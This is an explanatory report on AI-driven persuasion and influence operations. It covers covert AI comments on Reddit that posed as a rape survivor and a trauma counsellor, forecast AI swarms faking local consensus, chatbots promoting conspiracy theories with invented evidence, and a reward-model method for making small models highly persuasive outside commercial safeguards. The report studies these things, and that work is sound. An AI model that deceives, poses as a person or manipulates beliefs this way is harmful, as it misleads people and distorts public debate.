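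| Fish Food (Russia) | Posts and translations | 57 to over 150,000 views in one batch | High 3 |
| Trolling Stone (several countries) | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical post; articles on Argentinian news sites | Low 4 |
| No Bell (Russia) | Articles and posts | About 3,000 followers at most; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles (Iran) | Editing articles, writing to editors | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
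| Dark Clark (Russia) | Internal reports, translation, editing | Public comment by politicians in several countries | 5 |

The category is based on where the material spread and doesn't measure how many people believed it. Trolling Stone ranks above Fish Food because some news sites ran its articles, although hardly anyone reacted to its posts.

Dark Clark is the only operation OpenAI has placed in Category 5, and people did much of its work. Its operators used the name Mia Clark to hire researchers in Latin America for a "Social Research Center". The researchers apparently did not know whom they were working for. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research.

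The operation also spread fake audio, including a recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI* reports that the Bolivian government issued a denial. The denial counts as breakout on the scale, but it may also have stopped people from believing the recording.

These reports cover only the operations that companies detected on their own products, and more careful operators may go undetected. The Chinese law-enforcement user described teams using their own machines to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, so no provider can read the prompts. OpenAI also has an interest in concluding that its product made little difference. Outside checks have become harder in the United States, where three federal agencies cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign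 campaigns, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

The same user's reports do support the finding of low reach. One recorded over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. The operators had little reason to understate their success to their superiors.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

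Threat reports rarely show what operators could do before they had a language model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) does this for DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators began using an OpenAI model in September 2023, mainly to rewrite other outlets' stories with a slant. The study examines nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the change.

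ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that a Russian propaganda site roughly doubled its output and covered a wider range of topics after it began using AI. Researchers asked American readers to rate articles from before and after the change. On average, the readers found the later articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

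This evidence comes from one site, whose operators may have changed their staff or strategy at the same time. Researchers showed the articles to the readers, so the ratings don't measure how many people would have found the site on their own. Readership may not have grown in proportion to the number of articles.

Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* describes an earlier experiment that compared AI propaganda with human propaganda more directly. Researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran, and had the 2020 model GPT-3 write articles making the same claims. They tested both sets on 8,221 Americans. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions.

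### The secret experiment on Reddit

Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there.

They tried three approaches. In the simplest, a model wrote a reply after reading only the post. In the second, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and the reply was tailored to that profile. The third used a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas.

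The draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, claimed that the AI comments won deltas, the marks users award to comments that change their view, three to six times as often as human comments. Replies tailored to guesses about the post's author succeeded about 18% of the time and untailored replies about 17%, so the tailoring added almost nothing. The third approach succeeded about 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for people.

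The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, although the researchers had told the model that the users had given informed consent. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, but the bots had posed as people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

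The researchers defended the deception as the only realistic way to study a serious danger, and said that a person had checked every comment before posting it. The moderators rejected this defense, pointing out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's posts without experimenting on its members. The university's ethics commission issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish. The experiment caused process harm, as defined in the first section, even when a reply contained a good argument.

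The numbers are weak evidence of a persuasive effect. The draft never went through peer review, and nobody outside the team has checked the data. Bots and people were not randomly assigned to comparable posts. A delta is also a public courtesy from someone who asked to hear the other side, not a change measured on a private attitude scale. The bots also invented life stories, so posters may have responded more to a supposed survivor's experience than to the reasoning.

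The experiment is better evidence that AI accounts can pass as members of a community. Its accounts took part for four months without the moderators noticing, although Reddit said its systems had detected many of them.

### AI swarms

The Zurich accounts needed no followers because they joined conversations that were already under way. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, predicts that future campaigns will do this on a large scale. A swarm is a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards a common goal. The agents each write differently, and as a group they adjust their messages to how people respond. They need little human supervision, and one operator could run thousands of them.

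Disinformation campaigns can exploit how people judge what others think. If a resident hears the same complaint from a dozen neighbours who seem to have reached it independently, she may assume it is the local view and keep her doubts to herself. AI agents posing as neighbours could spend months discussing schools and football to earn trust, then each introduce the complaint in different words.

The number of agents required depends on how many members usually comment. Suppose a residents' group has 3,000 members but only 40 comment in a typical week. Twenty agents would make up a third of the active commenters but less than 1% of the membership.

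Parts of this already exist. The network that Anthropic exposed used Claude to manage about 100 lasting personas, and the Zurich bots passed as ordinary members. According to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), the company Cyabra examined 274,000 posts about six races in the 2026 American midterm campaign and judged that about one in nine came from inauthentic accounts. In Georgia, such accounts wrote a quarter of the replies to two candidates for governor.

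Those figures depend on Cyabra's ability to recognise fake accounts, and the company says people run some of these accounts. Cyabra did not establish who was behind the networks and found no evidence that they had changed votes. Real users received 99.8% of the views on X, so fake accounts can write many of the posts without getting a large share of the views.

A swarm that runs and improves itself with minimal supervision is still a forecast. The Chinese operation against dissidents reportedly employed 300 people in one province alone, though Schroeder and colleagues give good reasons to expect fewer people and more automation. The claim that a swarm's false consensus would change what a community believes is also a forecast, because nobody has measured how much coordinated agents shift opinion in a real community.

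### Writing for chatbots

Operators can also try to spread false claims through the chatbots people already use. If a developer collects a page containing a false claim as training text, the model may learn the claim and repeat it long afterwards. Many chatbots also search the web to answer questions, so a new page can affect their answers at once. Researchers call deliberate attempts to exploit either route "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

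The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish propaganda in many languages and attract few human readers. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time.

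That figure does not describe ordinary use, because the audit, by the company NewsGuard, tested claims the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts assumed the falsehood was true or asked for an article based on it. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found disinformation in 5% of the answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. The references mostly appeared when reliable sources had published little on the subject. The researchers concluded that the chatbots drew on the network because of these gaps, and that there was little evidence of successful grooming.

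In the last weeks of the midterm campaign, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, the Texas Democrat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* warns that a chatbot can give a false claim more credibility than a social media post can. The video appeared on 20 October and the Council published its account on 2 November. Training a new model on the claims would normally take longer than that, so the tools probably found them through web search.

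## How far a conversation with a model changes minds

A chatbot can respond to a person's specific objections, whereas a propaganda post makes the same case to everyone who sees it, and its author rarely learns why a reader disagreed. Suppose a city wants to close its centre to cars, and a leaflet for the plan focuses on clean air. A woman who already cares about clean air may still oppose the plan because her mother cannot walk from the bus stop to the clinic. If she tells a chatbot this, the model generates its reply from the whole exchange, so it can describe how other cities give permits to disabled residents. If she answers that such permits are hard to get, it can address that next.

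There are two reasons to expect dialogue to persuade better than a fixed message. The model can address the person's particular doubt, and having to reply may make them think harder about the arguments. The second reason comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) summarise in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. In this theory, people who are willing and able to think about a message respond to its arguments, while others rely on cues such as how credible the speaker seems.

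Not every experiment finds that tailoring or conversation makes AI more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues compared a generic AI-written message about controversial American issues with messages tailored to the reader and with exchanges meant to make people think. Neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. A chatbot may therefore persuade people mainly through good arguments, some of which would have worked nearly as well in a static message.

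### Early comparisons with human persuaders

In the GPT-3 propaganda experiment described in the previous section, the model's articles persuaded nearly as many readers as the originals. Hölbling and colleagues pooled that experiment with six others. They searched five databases up to May 2025 for studies that directly compared language models with human persuaders. The seven studies that met their criteria had 17,422 participants in total and supplied 12 comparisons.

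The studies show no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The models' average lead was 0.02 standard deviations, with an uncertainty interval of −0.05 to 0.09. If answers to a question have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, that is a lead of 0.6 points, with an interval from 1.4 points behind to 2.8 points ahead.

The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, which is unsurprising because the tasks differed so much. In one study, GPT-3 wrote short messages in favour of vaccination, and participants rated how effective the messages seemed. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held live conversations with people taking a quiz and tried to steer their answers. An average across such tasks is little help in predicting how a current model would do in any one of them.

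Only five of the 12 comparisons involved conversation. Considered on its own, whether people had a conversation or read a single message made almost no difference to how persuasive models were compared with people. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the format together with the model and the topic, conversation gave the models an advantage of about half a standard deviation over single messages, a very large effect if real. But the same analysis ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, and it estimates six numbers from 12 results. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the analysis may be fitting noise.

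### Voters in three countries

Hause Lin, David Rand and their colleagues tested how conversations with chatbots persuade voters during real election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and asked how likely each was to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

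The voters had also written down the reasons for their preference, and the researchers passed those reasons to the chatbot, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. This let the model address a voter's reasons from its first message. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, that each conversation had three rounds and that the researchers told the model to stay respectful and factual.

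A conversation with a chatbot promoting a candidate raised support for that candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump.

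*Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* reports that one in 21 participants who had not planned to vote for Harris changed their stated vote, as did one in 35 of those who had not planned to vote for Trump (about 5% and 3%). Some of these people would probably have given a different answer the second time anyway.

The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, where the team ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before each country's 2025 national election. In Canada the chatbots argued for the Liberal Mark Carney or the Conservative Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland for the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski or the right-wing Karol Nawrocki. In many cases opposition voters moved by 10 points or more (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). About one in ten participants in each country said they would change their vote. Effects also reached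 double digits in a smaller experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts, on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

One likely explanation is how much people already knew. By 2024 Americans had been hearing about Trump as a politician for nine years, so a chatbot could tell them little that they had not already considered. Carney had entered elected politics only months before, and few Massachusetts voters are likely to have had a settled view on psychedelics. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, which fits this explanation.

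Even the American effect is larger than that of most campaign advertising. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. The comparison is somewhat loose, because a point on a preference scale is not a percentage point of votes, and three rounds of conversation take more of a voter's time than a television ad. About a third of the conversations' effect remained a month later. If the American average shrank by the same proportion, it would then be a point or less.

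The chatbots were most persuasive when they discussed policy and gave evidence, and less so when they discussed a candidate's personality. Most of their claims were accurate. But in all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, although all were told to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this reflects an imbalance in what the models learned. If a model's training text contains fewer accurate arguments for one side, a model told to argue for that side may use false ones instead. The result does not show that the candidates themselves were less truthful, since nobody compared their claims with the chatbots'.

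The experiments also suggest that political attitudes are easier to weaken than to strengthen. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, 1,968 people talked to GPT-4 about issues such as housing and immigration. The researchers told the model to strengthen the participant's stated view, weaken it or discuss something non-political. Conversations meant to weaken a view made people less confident in it for up to 21 days, but those meant to strengthen it had no detectable effect. This may be partly because someone who already rates her confidence at 90 out of 100 can raise it by only 10 points. People may also have already heard the arguments for their own side.

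### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still measurable two months later. The result attracted attention because a conspiracy theory usually comes with an explanation for why the official evidence is false. A model can respond to the particular detail that convinced a believer when the believer brings it up, while a leaflet that rebuts the best-known version of the theory may not address that detail.

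The experiment did not show whether the model succeeded because it was right. If accurate arguments have an inherent advantage, a model that promotes conspiracy theories should be less persuasive than one that debunks them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Fact-checking software classified about nine in ten of these theories as false. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again after the conversation. The study had no control group, because earlier participants who had talked to the AI about an unrelated subject barely changed their beliefs. The figures below are therefore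 the differences between the two ratings.

| Model | Participants | Change when the model promoted the theory | Change when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,272 in all, divided among four models | +23.2 | −17.1 |
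| Gemini 3 Pro | | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the model promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version already tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. Participants also preferred the model that misled them, rating its arguments as stronger and saying it had given them more new information. This may be partly because they had picked theories they found plausible, so arguing against the theory also meant questioning their judgement.

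Debunking had one advantage that the averages hide, because it changed more people's beliefs by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of the people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the group whose model promoted conspiracy theories. The promoting model persuaded many people that there might be something in the theory, whereas debunking led a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

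The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In conversations promoting conspiracy theories, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the effect on belief fell by almost two thirds. Debunking worked about as well as before. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was told to promote the theory, it failed to do so and often argued against it.

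The instruction did not entirely remove the effect. A model that makes only true statements can still stress the suspicious ones and leave out the context that explains them. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering". It works like the true stories about plane crashes in the first section, and checking each claim separately would not catch it.

The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their normal safeguards, but the prompt allowed them to invent evidence. More than 80% of the claims Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 made in favour of the theories were false. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most, although a smaller share of its supporting claims, about 41%, were false. Only GPT-5.2 resisted the instructions. It mostly refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was told to convince.

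Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. In the same experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. After conversations promoting it, that share rose by less than 9 points with each of the three models that mostly complied, and none of those increases was statistically clear. Worry about their reputations may make people reluctant to repeat a doubtful claim in public. No one published anything, though, and participants' private beliefs had still changed.

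### What correction achieved

At the end of the experiments, the researchers told people in the promotion groups that the model had deceived them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below the starting level. With standard GPT-4o, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level.

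One participant began 49% sure that the government was using aircraft trails to control behaviour. The participant's certainty rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. This was an extreme case, but average certainty also rose and then fell.

The corrections had advantages that are rare outside an experiment. They came straight after the false claims, from someone who knew what the model had said, and they included an admission that it had been lying. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out, and fact-checkers cannot see the conversation. The results show that people do not keep a belief merely because a chatbot argued them into it, but they do not show how well a correction works a month later. Belief probably ended below its starting level because the correction was itself a debunking conversation, which would have lowered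 belief in the theory anyway.

### Debaters and professional fundraisers

Most early comparisons set models against ordinary people or written messages. A debating system that IBM researchers described in 2021 could not yet match professional debaters. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, in 100 text debates against 20 experienced debaters. Judges who did not know which side was the model gave it 51.2% of the wins, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. It did better than the humans on clarity and confidence but was level with them on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality.

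Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, directly measured whether persuaders changed the mind of the person they were talking to, rather than whether judges thought they had won a debate. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to convince, and registered their plans for all four before collecting data.

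In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals. They then chatted by text with a model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral subject. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The models came from several companies, and the researchers told them to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in an earlier study of 19 models.

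The researchers recruited four groups of people to compete against AI at persuasion. The first were ordinary people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The second came from the same website but had first competed in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters also chose the ten proposals that every group had to argue for. The fourth were fundraisers from a British canvassing firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. To motivate the participants, the researchers gave £1,000 to the best persuader in every group except the first.

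| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Received the proposals 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
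| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with the coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's effect was about 13 points, so the elite debaters' effect was nearly two thirds as large. AI also won over a larger share of the people who had opposed a proposal. After talking to AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

The coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and reread their own conversations. They could also see how far each conversation had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

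The gap narrowed more than the table shows. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the coached debaters with AI's score in the same experiment, but the other rows use AI's average across three experiments. If every comparison uses AI's score from the same experiment, AI's lead over the debaters falls from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it.

No individual persuader beat AI either, and the highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most persuaders had only about 10 to 25 conversations each, and the statistical method pulls uncertain scores towards the group's average. When the researchers removed that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were nominally above AI's, fewer than chance alone would produce. Someone more persuasive than AI could still exist, but such people must be rare even among champions.

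### When the model had to write at human speed

The debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the models down and made them write shorter messages.

The delay was easy to impose, but models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers set each model a new target length every day:

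new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the human average, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the conversations completed. Suppose the human average is 54 words and a model has averaged 64 halfway through. Its new target is (54 − 0.5 × 64) / 0.5 = 44 words, which would bring its final average to 54.

Under these limits, AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and an uncertainty interval of −1.7 to 1.6. So its advantage over even the best-prepared humans had depended on how much it could write in the time available. The limits cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and across the groups of humans and models, those that made more claims tended to persuade more.

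The slowed AI still wrote roughly a quarter more in total than the coached debaters. The two sides' messages were of similar length, but the AI's conversations lasted 6.4 turns on average, compared with 4.7 for the debaters. A stricter test would have limited the length of the whole conversation as well as each message, and the humans might then have come out slightly ahead.

### Money for charity

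People can move a slider on an attitude scale without giving anything up. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

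Talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation about something unrelated, while talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. AI persuaded more people to give, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave.

The ratio of three is uncertain because the canvassers' effect was small and could plausibly have been anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The lead in pence is a firmer result. The money was also a bonus the participants had just received from the researchers. Canvassers usually try to sign people up for something far more expensive, such as a monthly payment from their own bank account, and the experiment did not test whether AI would be better at that.

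### How long the difference lasted

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. From the first three experiments, 2,782 people replied, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

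Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave away.

A lasting effect of 1.9 points is small, but a single 14-minute conversation rarely has any measurable effect ten months later. The persistence of the effect also makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep that up for so long.

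### Is this superhuman persuasion?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Whether that has happened depends on whether the AI and the humans are held to the same speed and length. A campaign manager who wants to text voters cares about results and has no reason to give up the AI's speed, so the fair comparison for her is with the unrestricted model, which wins by 4 to 8 points. The experiment with equal speed and length, which was a tie, is the better test of whether AI understands people better than a champion debater does.

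In the comparison that favours AI, the humans also worked under unusual restrictions. They could not paste in text or type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message from scratch. Hackenburg and colleagues imposed these restrictions to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed people down. A real campaign would give its staff prepared answers to common objections, and nobody has tested how much of the gap between humans and AI that would close.

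Text favors AI because people type more slowly than they talk. A debater who types 54 words in 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. The same debater could speak a 294-word argument in about two minutes. If AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it provides, a spoken conversation should reduce it, especially against people who have spent years training to argue aloud. There is less reason to expect a human voice or face to help by itself, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. But those studies did not test a fast speaker against a model, and the canvassers, who normally work in person, have not yet competed with AI in person.

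The participants were also easier to engage than most voters. They had signed up for paid studies, were earning about £12 an hour, and many took part in several conversations. They could leave after the second turn, but most had a reason to stay and read. This helped the human persuaders too, so it does not by itself explain AI's lead. It may still have helped AI more, because someone who isn't being paid to read a stranger's messages is likely to lose interest sooner if they are 300 words long than if they are 50.

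Finally, all the human persuaders were strangers to the people they were trying to convince. Someone deciding how to vote, or whether to vaccinate a child, may ask a sister or a family doctor, who might give fewer facts per minute than a world champion but be more convincing because they are trusted. The experiments did not include people like that, or experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

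## What makes one model more persuasive than another

Before the contests with debaters and canvassers, a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared how well 19 models persuaded people on 707 British political issues. It also varied the models' training, their instructions and the personal details they received about each participant. The paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025.

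The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. British adults talked to a model for two to ten turns about a policy statement, which they rated from 0 to 100 before and after. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. In total, 42,357 people took part, many of them more than once, which brings the participant count to 76,977. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

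The participants were paid volunteers and not a representative sample of the country. This matters more for the absolute size of the effects than for comparisons between models, because every model was tested on the same kind of people.

### Conversations and fixed messages

Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved participants 6.1 points, and talking to GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points further. With GPT-4.5, the message was worth 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Conversation therefore added about half as much again in both cases. (The article puts GPT-4o's gain at 41%, but 2.9 is 48% of 6.1.)

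A month later, talking to GPT-4o had almost no advantage over its message. The effect of the conversation had fallen to 3.2 points and the effect of the message to 3.0, though the estimate for the message is uncertain, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5 points. Still, these figures show no sign of the longer-lasting persuasion that the elaboration likelihood model predicts for people who engage with an argument.

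Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversations over messages, even immediately afterwards. But both moved people only 2.5 to 4 points, and the experiments could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 points. If a message moved people 3 points and a conversation moved them 4.5, the researchers could easily have missed the difference.

### Size

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into its first round of training on text. For the open models in the study, the figures follow a common approximation:

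compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ training operations.

To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave most of the open models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to persuasion. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.8 points more persuasion. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved people 1.2 points, barely distinguishable from zero. Llama 405B moved them 8.7 points.

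Across all the models, including commercial ones, the trend was slightly weaker:

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new compute ÷ old compute)

Doubling the compute adds about half a point under this formula, and multiplying it by 100 adds 3.2. Each additional point requires a little more than four times the compute.

The link between compute and persuasiveness largely disappears among models that companies had post-trained themselves. Among these models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, with an uncertainty interval of −1.2 to 1.9. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025 was the most persuasive at 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1). Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4.5 used about six times as much compute as GPT-4o, and Grok 3 about twelve times as much.

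The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gain to post-training because the two versions are thought to be the same size, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed.

A comparison in the study's supplement supports the researchers' explanation without relying on guesses about a commercial model. Qwen1.5 72B moved people 6.3 points after the researchers' ordinary post-training and 8.7 points after its developer's post-training. By the formula, getting the same gain from more compute would take about 30 times as much.

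### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. First, they selected 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment and trained open models to imitate them. This increased persuasion by only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. One possible reason is that some of those conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to convince, so the open models may have learned to copy words that made no difference.

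The second method used a reward model. The team trained GPT-4o further on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much the participant's opinion had changed, so that it could predict the eventual change from an unfinished conversation. They used its scores to choose between drafts of each reply, rather than to retrain the persuading model.

Suppose a woman opposes closing her city centre to cars because her mother would be unable to reach the clinic, and she has just objected that disabled permits are hard to get. The persuading model writes 12 different replies, which vary because it chooses each word partly at random. One might describe how quickly another city issues permits, another might include a question about her mother, and a third might return to air pollution. The reward model predicts how much her view will shift after each reply, given the conversation so far, and the system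 sends her the one with the highest score. The process repeats each time she answers. The third experiment used 20 drafts per turn.

How much this helps depends on how much the drafts differ and how well the reward model can tell them apart. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, a standard result in statistics gives the expected gain at each turn:

gain = r × s × m

Here s is the standard deviation of the drafts' effects, and r is the correlation between the predicted and true effects. The number m is how many standard deviations the best draft in a set typically lies above the average, about 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. If s is 1 point and r is 0.3, choosing from 12 drafts gains about 0.5 points per turn, and choosing from 20 gains about 0.6. Writing more drafts soon adds little, but a model whose drafts vary twice as much gains twice as much.

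In the experiments, the reward model added an average of 2.3 points to the open models' effect. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a good laptop. Its effect rose 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, which put it ahead of Llama 405B without a reward model (7.6) and about level with the August 2024 GPT-4o (8.6). Presumably the small model could already write some persuasive replies, but less consistently, and the reward model selected them.

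Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. Their experiment supports this only in part, because the reward model that chose every reply the small model sent was a version of GPT-4o, a large commercial model. The reward model had also been trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after. Anyone copying the method would need similar data, and a small reward model might not choose replies as well as GPT-4o did.

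The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistently, so there was less difference between the drafts it chose from. All the drafts at a given turn also followed the same instructions. Drafts written under different instructions would vary more, which might increase the gain.

### Personal data

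Many people fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it can find out about each person. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. In the simplest, the model received the participant's starting rating and written reasons for it. In the other two, the team trained the persuading model or the reward model with personal data that also included age, gender, education, ideology and party.

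Personalization added an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points, with an uncertainty interval of 0.2 to 0.6. No method of personalization added a full point. In the secret Reddit experiment, replies tailored to guesses about the post's author were also barely more persuasive than untailored ones.

Other researchers have drawn more worrying conclusions about personalization. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 debate people with and without personal details about them, and Matz and colleagues (2024) had a model write messages to suit readers' psychological profiles. Hackenburg and colleagues cite both among the work that stresses the outsized power of personalization. Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain from tailoring messages to the reader, but a gain of 0.4 points would have been far too small for their experiments to detect.

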